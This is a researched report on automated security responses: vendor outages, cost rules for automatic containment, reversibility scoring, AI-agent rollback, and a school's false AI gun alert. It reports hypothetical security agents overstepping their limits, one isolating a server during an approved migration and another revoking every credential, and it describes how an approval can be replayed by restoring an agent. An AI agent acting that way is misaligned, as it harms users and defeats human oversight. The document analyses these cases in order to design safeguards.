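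However, an old copy becomes less useful as attackers change their methods, and a machine running on last month's rules may appear to be working normally. The system should therefore raise an alarm when it falls back on an old copy, and engineers should set a maximum age for that copy. If there is no usable copy, as can happen on a new machine or after a change in the input format, the system has to fail open or closed.

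Whether a control should fail open or closed depends mainly on what it protects. An online shop that loses its bot filter for three hours may suffer some automated abuse, but if the filter blocks everyone, the shop makes no sales. A login system that fails open, however, could admit anyone to a company's internal files. On 18 November, Cloudflare's Access product, which controls who can reach customers' internal applications, failed closed. Most people who tried to log in saw an error page, and nobody reached an application without being checked. People who had already logged in could keep working.

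Whether a filter should fail open or closed also depends on who can crash it. If only the vendor's own data file can do so, failing open exposes customers during a rare accident. But if an outsider can crash it by sending an unusually large request, failing open gives attackers a way to switch it off. If the filter fails closed, an attacker could crash it to take the website offline, so neither setting makes up for software that crashes on unexpected input.

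Customers can also bypass a broken control themselves. A website owner can change its DNS records, which tell browsers where to find the site, to send visitors directly to its own servers. That may restore the site, but it also removes Cloudflare's firewall. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for organisations to ask after the November outage, including who approved emergency DNS changes, whether staff had moved work to personal devices, and whether anyone planned to undo the workarounds. If nobody reverses the DNS changes, a site can remain unprotected for months after a three-hour outage.

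### Cloudflare's repair programme

Cloudflare published its *Code Orange* plan on 19 December 2025 and promised to meet its main goals by the end of March 2026. Before it finished the work, a change made under the plan caused another outage.

The outage, on 20 February 2026, affected customers who use their own internet addresses on Cloudflare's network. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that engineers were automating the removal of addresses that customers no longer wanted on the network. The new task was meant to fetch only the addresses awaiting deletion, but a bug in its request made the server return all customer-owned addresses, and the task began deleting them. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of the total, between 17:56 and 18:46 UTC, when an engineer shut it down. The outage did not involve a detection model or rule.

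Stopping the task took less than an hour, but the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, mostly because engineers had to restore the settings. Cloudflare restored about 800 blocks of addresses at around 20:20. For the other 300 or so, the servers had also lost the settings that linked the addresses to Cloudflare's services, and engineers finished restoring those by hand at 23:03. Putting back the old program doesn't bring back data that the new program has deleted. Cloudflare was building a system to save snapshots of such settings and return to them quickly, but it admitted that the system was "not in Production today", as quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026).

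In spring 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented the November and December outages. This claim and the changes listed in the table are both the company's own account.

| Problem in the 2025 outages | What Cloudflare says it has changed |
|---|---|
| Configuration changes reached every server at once | A system called Snapstone releases most of them in stages, monitors the results and rolls back automatically |
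| A file that the software could not read brought down the proxy | Services keep the last good version where possible, and otherwise fail open or closed depending on the service |
| Staff could not reach their repair tools | Engineers have backup access to 18 key services |
| Few people could use the emergency procedures | More than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April 2026 |

Cloudflare has also begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and it updates the copy for free customers first. This reduces the number of people one bad change can affect, but it means that free customers test changes for paying customers. The company also uses automated reviewers to check all of its code against written engineering rules. One rule bans the programming shortcut that made the newer proxy crash in November instead of handling the error.

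These measures address the causes of the two outages, so the claim is plausible. Staged release would have exposed the oversized feature file while it affected only a small part of the network, at least on the newer proxy, where it caused obvious errors. On the older proxy, the file produced scores of zero and no error pages, so a system that monitored only errors would have continued the release. To catch misclassifications, the system must also monitor changes in the share of visitors, messages or files that are blocked. A sudden fall in blocking could mean either fewer attacks or a rule that has stopped working. The first group to receive a release must also be large enough for the change to show.

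Emergency access matters because Cloudflare protects its own tools with its own security products. In both 2025 outages, those products kept engineers from tools they needed, and some internal systems were also down. Emergency access that depends on the normal login system would fail with it. Cloudflare already had emergency access before the outages, but only for a handful of people and a few tools. Giving it to more people shortens an outage but also gives attackers more accounts to steal. An organisation can reduce that risk by raising an alarm whenever someone uses emergency access and making it expire after a few hours.

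Customers can also face delays when they try to withdraw their own rules. Outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026), which relays the company's status notices, reports that updates to some of Cloudflare's firewall lists and blocking rules were running late on 25 November 2026. A customer who had just blocked the wrong visitors might have had to wait for the correction to take effect. The next day, outages.live relayed a notice that the control panel was partly down, but that security features already running on the network were not affected.

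### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

A vendor can withdraw a faulty file quickly and still be unable to repair the machines that have already loaded it. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file to help its Falcon security software detect a new attack technique on Windows computers, but the file made computers crash. CrowdStrike released a corrected version 78 minutes later. OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026) reports a Microsoft estimate that the fault had by then hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

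Falcon crashed while reading its own rules, which were hand-written descriptions of suspicious behaviour. It did not misclassify a harmless program as a threat. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) states that these rules are separate from the learned models in the same product.

The fault had been in the software since February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a new type of rule. The definition of that type listed 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because every rule accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. But one rule in the July file required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, reached memory outside the list, and crashed Windows.

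Several layers of testing had missed the mismatch. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all accepted any value in the 21st field, and so did the first rules it released to customers. The tool that checked new files relied on the definition, which specified 21 inputs. None of the checks ran the new rule in the actual program before release. CrowdStrike also did not release these files in stages, so it could not use failures on the first machines to protect the rest.

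The corrected file protected computers that had not yet loaded the bad one. A crashed computer had to start up and connect to the internet before it could download the correction, but Falcon loads early in start-up so that it can catch malware that does the same. Many computers therefore crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them one by one. Some were working again within hours. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the company withdrew the file.

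CrowdStrike has corrected the mismatch and added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. It also tests every new rule file more thoroughly and releases it to successive groups of machines, watching for crashes, slowdowns and sudden jumps in false positives before widening the release. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) lists the change to staged releases as complete, along with new controls that let customers choose how they receive these updates. A hospital could use the controls to update a few office computers before those on its wards, although the wards would wait longer for protection against new attacks.

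Microsoft (2024) also announced that security vendors in its partner programme would have to release all updates to their security products gradually and monitor the results. It has been reducing vendors' need to run software in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a single error can crash the computer. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) promised partners an early version of a platform that lets security products run outside the kernel, as ordinary programs do. *What's next* (2026) announced the platform's general release for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

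Microsoft has added Quick Machine Recovery for computers that cannot start. Windows detects a widespread start-up failure, connects to Microsoft's update service from a separate recovery system, and downloads a fix. This would address the main difficulty of July 2024, but Microsoft's *When threats rise, Windows security matters* says the feature is off in the Pro and Enterprise editions until an administrator enables it. The same page also describes point-in-time restore, which returns a computer to a saved snapshot. The snapshot includes the user's files, so a restore could also undo recent work stored on that computer.

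The new platform will not help until security vendors move their products to it. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* reports a timetable covering eight vendors. It also notes that a security product outside the kernel can still freeze, slow the computer down or apply a wrong rule. But the computer is more likely to keep running, so it can still download a corrected rule.

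## Which actions should a system take without waiting for a person?

If an organisation can undo a wrong action in half an hour, it can let its security system act on much weaker evidence than if undoing the action took a day.

### The cost rule

Suppose a detector flags a computer, and the system must either isolate it now or leave it running. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the loss that isolating the computer now would avert, and *H* the harm of isolating it if it turns out to be harmless. Acting averts *L* with probability *p* and causes *H* with probability 1 − *p*, so it pays when

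*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* × (*L* + *H*) > *H*, and therefore

*p* > *H* / (*L* + *H*)

The harm builds up until someone reverses the action, and part of it may remain after that:

*H* = hourly harm × hours until reversal + residual effect

In this invented example, isolating a compromised computer averts a loss of $200,000, and isolating a harmless one costs $5,000 an hour.

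| Time until reversal | Residual effect | *H* | Acting pays when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | None | $2,500 | 1.2% |
| 24 hours | None | $120,000 | 37.5% |
| Half an hour | $500,000 | $502,500 | 72% |

An alarm with a 10% chance of being right would justify isolation in the first row but not in the other two. Cutting the reversal time from a day to half an hour lowers the threshold about thirtyfold. But fast reversal helps only with harm that stops when the action is reversed. In the third row, the isolation might have ruined a production batch that takes weeks to replace, and even an instant reversal would lower the threshold only to 71%.

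In 2008, *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* argued for choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost instead of the one least likely to be wrong. It assumed that a false alarm does much less harm than a missed intrusion. That is reasonable when a false alarm takes up ten minutes of an analyst's time, but not when it leads the system to disconnect the payroll server.

*L* is easy to overstate because it covers only the loss that acting immediately would prevent. If an analyst would look at the alarm within an hour anyway, *L* is the loss that would occur during that hour. Applying Unit 42's 22% rate of data theft within an hour reduces *L* in the example from $200,000 to $44,000 and raises the threshold to about 5% for a half-hour reversal and 73% for a 24-hour one.

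An alarm raised at three in the morning may not be reviewed until nine, so *L* is closer to its full value. That favours automatic action at night, when most ransomware arrives. However, a mistaken action may also not be reversed until nine. Automatic containment at night therefore works best on machines that people use only during the day, because wrongly isolating one does little harm before morning.

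### Where the rule can mislead

The rule requires the probability that an alarm is a real threat, and a detector's score often isn't that probability. Scores are well calibrated if they match how often threats occur, so that, for example, about 30% of the cases scored 0.30 are threats. A model trained on data in which half the examples were attacks will usually give scores that are too high on a live network, where attacks are rare. An organisation can check calibration by grouping past alarms by score and counting the real threats in each group. Checking scores near a threshold of 1.2% takes a lot of data, because analysts would have to review thousands of alarms to reliably tell a group with 1% threats from one with 2%.

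The rule also treats each action separately, although the same staff have to reverse all the mistakes. At a threshold of 1.2%, the system breaks even when it isolates 80 harmless computers for every compromised one. If it isolates 80 harmless computers in one morning, and a single analyst needs half an hour to release each, the last owner waits 40 hours and the average owner about 20. That average wait raises *H* from $2,500 to about $101,000, so the threshold should have been about 34%. An organisation can rely on a half-hour reversal only if the system makes few mistakes at a time.

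Attackers can provoke false alarms. If ten failed logins lock an account, anyone who knows a colleague's username can lock that colleague out. An attacker who knows what triggers isolation can imitate it on a harmless server so that the defender's system takes the server offline. Attackers can also set off hundreds of alarms to keep analysts busy. Evidence that an outsider can easily fake is therefore a poor basis for a disruptive action, however well it predicted attacks in the past.

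Many organisations also can't put a dollar figure on *L* or *H*. *Survivor* (2019), which proposes a way to choose responses to an intrusion, assumes that accurate asset values and records of past intrusions are unavailable. It rates the cost of each response in words such as "low" and "high", and notes that these ratings are prone to bias. Rough ratings can still distinguish an action that makes a user log in one extra time from one that stops a factory.

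Finally, the rule compares acting with not acting, but a system can also wait for more evidence. *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (2020) calculated the best plan for a very small model network with unreliable sensors. In one case, the false-positive rate was 10% and the attacker had a 90% chance of doing nothing at each turn. The defender could wait before making an overt response, because a slow attacker does little damage in the time it takes to get another sensor reading. The plan also had to allow for a run of false positives hiding a computer that was compromised. With a fast attacker, the same delay could allow much more damage.

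### Design features that make automatic action safer

A system should compare isolation with milder actions as well as with doing nothing. Suppose that making the user sign in again would avert $100,000, half the loss, and would cost $500 if the user turned out to be harmless. The extra login is then better than doing nothing whenever *p* is above 0.5%. Isolation with a 24-hour reversal is better than doing nothing above 37.5%, but better than the extra login only above about 54%. The system should therefore ask for the login when *p* is between 0.5% and 54%. If the designer considered only isolation, the system would isolate users between 37.5% and 54% who should only have been asked to sign in again.

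**Automatic expiry.** A time limit caps the hours in *H*. If isolation ends after four hours unless someone renews it, the hourly harm adds up to at most $20,000, and the threshold is about 9% even if nobody notices the mistake. A real attacker also gets back in after four hours, so the system should alert a person well before the deadline and extend the isolation if new evidence has appeared. Expiry is especially useful for blocked internet addresses, since an address that an attacker used last week may belong to someone else today.

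**Stronger evidence for critical machines.** If a flagged server costs $100,000 an hour when it is offline and reversing its isolation takes half an hour, the threshold for isolating it is 20% instead of 1.2%. The organisation can require a second indicator before the system isolates such a server, or exempt the server and leave the decision to a person. An exemption is riskier because an attacker could discover it and target a machine that the system will never isolate, and a real attack is likely to cause a greater loss on a critical server. A second indicator is usually better if it comes from a different source and would not be wrong for the same reason as the first.

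**Caps on actions.** A cap limits the damage from a faulty rule by stopping the system after it isolates, say, 20 devices in an hour. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes such limits in a system that repairs network faults at a major cloud provider. The system restricts how often its AI agents can act and how many devices they can affect at once. Before each repair, it assesses which services and customers would be affected if the repair failed, whether other equipment could take over, and whether work already in progress would worsen the impact. If the estimated impact exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the repair and passes it to an engineer.

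Malik's system also loses autonomy when its repairs fail. If too many fail for one type of fault, it gets less autonomy for that type, and if failures rise across all types, it can be restricted to giving advice. Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network, reports that the system resolves over 90% of well-understood faults without a person. He also reports that fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, and that none of those repairs visibly affected customers. These are the developer's own figures, given without the number of incidents. They also cover only faults in network equipment, so they do not show how the system would handle an attacker, who might deliberately try to trigger the wrong repair.

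A cap limits correct actions as well as wrong ones. If ransomware is spreading across 200 computers, a system that can disconnect only 20 leaves the other 180 connected. An attacker could also use up the cap with false alarms before starting the real attack. When the system reaches the cap, it should alert a person immediately, and that person needs a quick way to raise the cap if the threat is real.

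**A saved prior state and a prepared reversal.** Malik's system saves a device's configuration before changing it and restores the saved copy automatically if checks after the repair fail. A security system needs similar records. If it removes an account from 14 access groups to contain a threat, enabling the account later won't restore its access unless the system has recorded those groups. Before the system acts, the reversal also needs a written procedure and somebody with permission to carry it out, because without them the half hour in the calculation is only a guess.

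### Letting only reversible actions run alone

A simple policy is to let the system take reversible actions by itself and require a person's approval for the rest. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, propose this for an AI system that investigates attackers moving from one computer to another. A learned model decides which evidence to gather, and a language model explains the result to an analyst. The design has three tiers:

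| Tier | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reading logs, querying endpoint software | The system |
| Reversible containment | Quarantining an inbox | The system, after a second AI model has checked the reasoning |
| Irreversible or high-stakes action | Disconnecting a computer, shutting down part of the network | A person, by clicking an approval button |

For every action it proposes, the system must write a script that reverses it. The script goes into the incident ticket, where an analyst can run it with one click. Before acting, the system tries the action on a simulated copy of the network, so that it does not quarantine the only working DNS server.

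Vallabhaneni and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the middle tier needs a person's approval. Their description of the architecture requires approval for any change to infrastructure, and a table of safeguards requires it for any configuration change, but their later account of the tiers lets reversible containment run automatically. An organisation adopting the design would first have to decide which rule applies, because that determines whether the system can contain threats by itself.

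The line between reversible and irreversible actions is also unclear. Vallabhaneni and colleagues classify ending a live session as reversible, although nobody can restore the session, and disconnecting a computer as irreversible, although reconnecting it is usually simple. The cost rule depends on how much harm remains after the reversal and how long the reversal takes. Wrongly disconnecting a computer for five minutes may do less damage than losing a session, so whether an action can be undone is only a rough guide.

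Their tests measured detection and speed. The team used 58 days of recorded activity from Los Alamos National Laboratory, covering 12,425 users and 17,684 computers and including a staged attack. On the last eight days, which the model had not seen in training, 91% of the alarms were correct, and the system found 87% of the labelled attack events. The median time from the first suspicious event to a written recommendation was 6.3 seconds, not counting human approval. The learned model could only choose among four kinds of lookup and a final verdict. The tests therefore did not show whether the containment, the reversal scripts or the simulated network would work, and no real employee lost access when the system was wrong.

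### Scoring how safely an action can be undone

A system can score each action by combining its reversibility with its blast radius, instead of sorting actions into two groups. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a score in GuardedAct, a system for repairing faults in the servers behind websites and apps. GuardedAct was not designed for security, but its formula could be applied to security actions too.

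When a fault occurs, a language model suggests repairs from a fixed list of five types. GuardedAct tries each one on a simulated copy of the servers and follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds. It looks at every service within three connections of the repair and works out how much of that time the service spends running much slower or producing many more errors. Adding these shares together, with busy services counting for more, gives the blast radius, *B*. The rollback-confidence score is

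score = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

Here *B*max is the largest blast radius among the repairs suggested for the incident, and *r* is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily people can undo that type of repair. Cai and colleagues set the values of *r* using 30 past recoveries that they had labelled by hand. GuardedAct carries out a repair by itself if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a person. For a repair with half the maximum blast radius, the formula gives these results:

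| Repair | *r* | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier configuration | 0.90 | 0.95 | Runs |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 0.725 | Runs |
| Shift traffic to other servers | 0.30 | 0.65 | Runs |
| Drain a server (stop sending it new work) | 0.20 | 0.60 | Runs, exactly at the threshold |
| Restart a service | 0.10 | 0.55 | Goes to a person |

At the maximum blast radius the score equals *r*, so only the configuration change would still run.

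The formula fails when the blast radius is zero, because the second term disappears and the score is 1 even for an action that nobody can undo. This could easily happen in security work, because GuardedAct measures blast radius by slowness and errors. Deleting the only copy of an employee's file slows nothing down, so it would receive a perfect score. A designer could fix this by setting a separate minimum for *r* and sending any action below it to a person, whatever the blast radius.

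The score also depends on the other suggestions. Suppose a restart has a blast radius of 2 and the largest among the suggestions is 4. The restart scores 0.55 and goes to a person. If the language model adds a suggestion with a blast radius of 8, the same restart scores 0.775 and runs automatically, although it is no safer. Dividing each blast radius by a fixed maximum, such as the largest the organisation will accept, would prevent this.

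Unlike the cost rule, the formula does not include the probability that the diagnosis is right. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GuardedAct can repair the wrong service if the repair looks harmless in the simulation.

The researchers tested GuardedAct on a sample social-network application with 30 running components. They injected five kinds of fault, such as an overloaded processor and a memory leak, 100 times each. They compared GuardedAct with three simpler methods, including a language model that carried out its own suggestions immediately.

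| Result over 500 trials | Language model acting directly | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|
| Application recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services damaged by the repair | 25.6% | 5.2% |
| Successful rollback when a repair failed | 55.0% | 90.0% |
| Average time to recover | 59.6 seconds | 61.4 seconds |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 35.0% |

The comparison somewhat favours GuardedAct, which could send a third of its actions to a person while the other methods had no such help. An average recovery time of about a minute also leaves a real engineer very little time to read a case and decide. Removing only the score check cut recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points, to about 70%, yet a simpler version with neither the check nor the simulation recovered in 78% of trials, which is hard to explain.

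As Cai and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the rate of harm fell from 12% to below 2%, but the share of cases going to a person rose from 5% to 80% and recovery fell from 94% to 65%. A security team would face a similar choice but would have to measure its own rates, because attackers, unlike memory leaks, adapt to a threshold.

### Declaring in advance where and when the system may act

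Some mistakes come from acting at the wrong time. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, borrow an idea from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself. A security team would similarly declare which machines its system may act on, at what times, how sensitive the data involved may be, and which actions the system may take. In their example, the system may isolate test machines by itself, but needs two people's approval to act on the accounts and services that customers depend on. During maintenance or a data migration, it may only give advice. It may never revoke every login in the organisation.

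Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a false ransomware alarm. An organisation has approved a bulk migration of files, during which a critical server renames large numbers of them. Ransomware typically does the same when it encrypts files, so a security agent cuts the server off from the network, ends its sessions and freezes the account it runs under. The isolation disrupts a service that customers use.

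The agent didn't know about the migration because nobody had included the migration window in its declared limits. The proposed fix is to have the agent advise rather than act when information about planned changes is missing, and to require two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates a server. Mass renaming and unusually heavy disk activity together would be weak evidence of ransomware, because a migration would produce both. A ransom note or a known malicious program would be much better evidence.

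In this scenario the organisation had rehearsed the rollback, and Kang and colleagues give it a passing mark for recovery. The rollback shortened the disruption, but the service still went down.

The mistake in their other scenario has wider effects. After maintenance, a server's clock is slightly wrong, so the server rejects the time-based codes that staff use to log in. An agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes everyone's credentials. No cap limits how many accounts it can affect. The agent could instead have slowed login attempts, asked for an extra check, or blocked only the source of the failures. Kang and colleagues would remove the agent's power to revoke all credentials and require two people to approve that action, one of them responsible for the organisation's accounts.

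*SecODD* also requires every reversible action to have a rehearsed rollback with a time limit. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act alone until a new rehearsal succeeds. This keeps the reversal time used in the cost rule realistic.

Declared limits can also create a security gap. If the agent only gives advice during maintenance, an attacker who learns the schedule can strike then. An attacker who can add a false entry to the maintenance calendar, or cut the agent's connection to it, could switch off automatic containment. The calendar therefore needs as much protection as the security system. How often declared limits would prevent a mistake or let in an attacker is unknown, because Kang and colleagues reasoned through both scenarios on paper and did not measure a working security team.

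### Why an AI agent's work is harder to undo

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of steps and carries them out with software tools. In security work, it might read an alert, disable an account, block an address and email the account's owner. Many agent systems save checkpoints of the agent's state so that the agent can return to an earlier point and try again.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that returning to a checkpoint by removing steps from an agent's transcript does not undo its file changes or outgoing requests. Some newer systems restore more than the transcript. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent's context and working environment to the same point, while keeping notes from the failed attempt. The system in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) deletes files the agent created after the checkpoint and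 restores those it changed, but it cannot take back an email the agent has sent.

The agent may then send the email again, because it no longer has a record of the first one. Ordinary programs avoid such repeats by giving each request a unique number, so that the receiving service can recognise a duplicate. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this protection can fail with agents. A language model may word the same request differently on each run, even at settings intended to make its output repeatable, and may also generate a new number. In the paper's example, an agent pays Bob $500 and then crashes. The system restores the agent to a point before the payment, the agent pays again under a new number, and the bank treats the second payment as a separate transaction.

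Zheng and colleagues tested this with one language model and a simulated bank. All ten runs that restored the agent from a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The test shows that the problem exists but not how common it is, because it had only ten runs of each kind and the team placed the checkpoint just before the payment. They also found reports of related faults, such as repeated emails and charges, in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

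Some security actions are harmless to repeat. Disabling an account twice, for example, has the same effect as disabling it once. But resetting a password a second time invalidates the first new password, which the user may already have received.

Restoring an agent can also bring back an approval that it has already used. Suppose a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. A dishonest employee then restores the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. In the simulation, this attack worked both times when the receiving service checked only that the approval was genuine. The attack failed when the service kept its own list of used approvals. A security team that requires approval for irreversible actions should therefore record used approvals outside the agent, where a restore cannot erase them.

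Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a similar outside log of every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request matched an earlier action, the agent would receive the old result instead of running the action again. If an important detail had changed, such as the recipient, the system would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. The team has not yet tested this design and notes that the second model could misjudge a request or that an attacker could manipulate it.

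A simpler safeguard is to hold outgoing actions in a queue and check them before release. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this has reduced irreversible mistakes. A queue suits a notice to a supplier, which can wait ten minutes, better than the isolation of a computer under attack. The same paper reports that temporary data left on the server that runs the model can still influence the agent after a rollback. In 25 of 63 audited cases, this data changed a protected decision even though the abandoned text was no longer part of the request.

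Research on agents has paid little attention to rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 exposed any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 435 works include benchmarks, surveys and background theory, so these counts don't show what share of working agents lack rollback. The count of 27 is also an estimate. Two people independently labelled a sample and agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as having rollback.

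The 27 also cover three different abilities: correcting the agent's own memory, backing out of a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues consider the last the rarest, and a security team needs it when an agent has disabled the wrong account or told a supplier that its email was malicious.

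## When does a human override stop a wrong decision in time?

Many of these designs leave drastic or doubtful actions to a person. That person can decide correctly and still fail to protect anyone if the decision takes effect too late or reaches the wrong people. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, safety staff recognised within two minutes that a gun alert was false, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes after the staff cancelled it.

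### The Kenwood High School alert

Omnilert sells software that uses a learned model to search security-camera images for guns. If the model's estimate passes a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and decide whether to forward it to the school district. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained district staff then validate or cancel the alert, and they call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

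On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside the school with three friends for a ride home from football practice. The times below come from the district, except the dispatch time, which comes from the students' later complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19:04 | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 19:05–19:06 | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police liaison officer review the alert and cancel it |
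| 19:17 | The principal, who has not seen the cancellation, reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 19:21 | The police send officers |
| 19:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police body-camera footage shows officers handcuffing and searching the students, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. Allen had been eating a bag of crisps, and the officers found no gun.

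Omnilert's monitoring staff had seen the image too, and passed it on as a gun. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the object still looked like a gun to most people, even when they knew it wasn't one (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*). Allen, who saw the image when police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of crisps. Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy.

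After receiving complaints, Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and published its findings in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner's report on the findings describes how the principal missed the cancellation. She opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the picture. Investigators found that zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could cause a user to overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff, and spoken to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

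The alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it provided no attendance logs, so the investigators could not verify this. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training.

Very few alerts need the police. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required police notification. At those rates, out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would need the police. Some of the other forwarded alerts involved replica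 weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the students' claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives goes further than the inspector general's figures.

Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, says the county has 12 false positives a day. Spread evenly over the district's 165 schools, that would be about one alert per school every two weeks. If 1% of alerts needed the police, a principal would see one of these about every four years. Few principals would have practice handling a real one, so a written procedure and a clear display matter more than experience.

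### What the company, the district and the students say

At first, both the company and the district said the technology had worked properly. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, Omnilert said the system "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and sending it for human review. The superintendent at the time, Myriam Rogers, said the program was supposed to raise an alert so that people could check it. A district spokesperson initially said the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with central security staff. About a week after the incident, the district announced retraining, and later agreed to adopt the inspector general's recommendations.

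This defence is partly right, because the review step caught the mistake quickly. But the system also sent an alarming picture to people who had no part in the decision, and it depended on them noticing a later message that the danger was over.

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a page by one of the groups representing them, lists the defendants as the company, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. The students allege that the principal did not check whether the alert was still active before sending a screenshot from the original alert to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the police. They also allege that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it properly before drawing their guns. They accuse the police of unlawful searches and Omnilert of negligence.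 No court has ruled on these claims.

The students want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Allen's family believes that racial bias played a part, although the inspector general found none.

Omnilert apologized. It said that everyone who received the alert had also received notice of the cancellation, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That is a stronger commitment than its first statement, in which it said its involvement ended once staff had marked the event as resolved.

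### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

An override works if it arrives before the harm, the person making it has the authority and information to decide, the cancellation reaches everyone who received the alarm, and it blocks the next step. Kenwood is unusual because timing was not the problem, as the safety staff had 17 minutes to spare. In the QNET case, the isolation happened too fast for an analyst to prevent it.

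The safety staff also had the authority to cancel and enough information to do so correctly. Under the district's written process, the principal had no authority to validate an alert, and she didn't know that colleagues had already cancelled this one. However, nothing prevented her from contacting the school's police officer. The district's confusion over whether she had followed protocol suggests that the limits of her role were not well understood, and an organisation can't rely on such limits unless people know them before they act.

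Omnilert says that the cancellation reached all the original recipients. Even if it did, they may not have read it. The principal was looking at an enlarged picture of a possible gun, and the cancellation was elsewhere on her phone. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. A safer version of the link would open a page showing the alert's current status, with "cancelled" written across the image at any zoom level.

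The alarm had also spread beyond the people who received the original alert. If the students' account is right, a screenshot went from the principal to the school's police officer and then to the police. A screenshot shows the image without the alert's status and can't be updated. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that, in the lawsuit's account, the responding officers had not seen the cancellation. Ten people in their department had been on the original alert list, but telling those ten about the cancellation would be of little use if the dispatchers didn't know about it.

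The same thing can happen with computers. Suppose an analyst clears an alert about a web address, but a colleague has already copied the address from the alert email into a firewall's block list. The firewall will keep blocking the address. For the cancellation to take effect, the organisation needs a record of everywhere the alert has gone, or a rule that other systems must check the alert's current status before acting on it.

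At Kenwood, the cancellation blocked only the steps inside Omnilert's system, and the phone call to the precinct took place outside it. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reported the inspector general's finding that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. There were still two chances to stop the response. According to the students' timeline, four minutes passed between the principal's report and the dispatch, enough time to check the alert's status, and another two passed before the first officer arrived.

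The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system, requiring dispatchers to verify an alert before sending officers, and telling the officers when a call began with an AI alert. These measures address the gap at Kenwood more directly than retraining, because they would still work if a principal forgot the training.

The inspector general suggested reviewing how many people receive each alert. With a shorter list, fewer people could pass on a cancelled alarm, but a school might not learn of a real gun if the central staff missed the alert. The district could notify principals only after the safety staff have made a decision. This would keep principals informed without sending them unchecked alerts, but in the Kenwood case it would have given the principal two minutes less warning.

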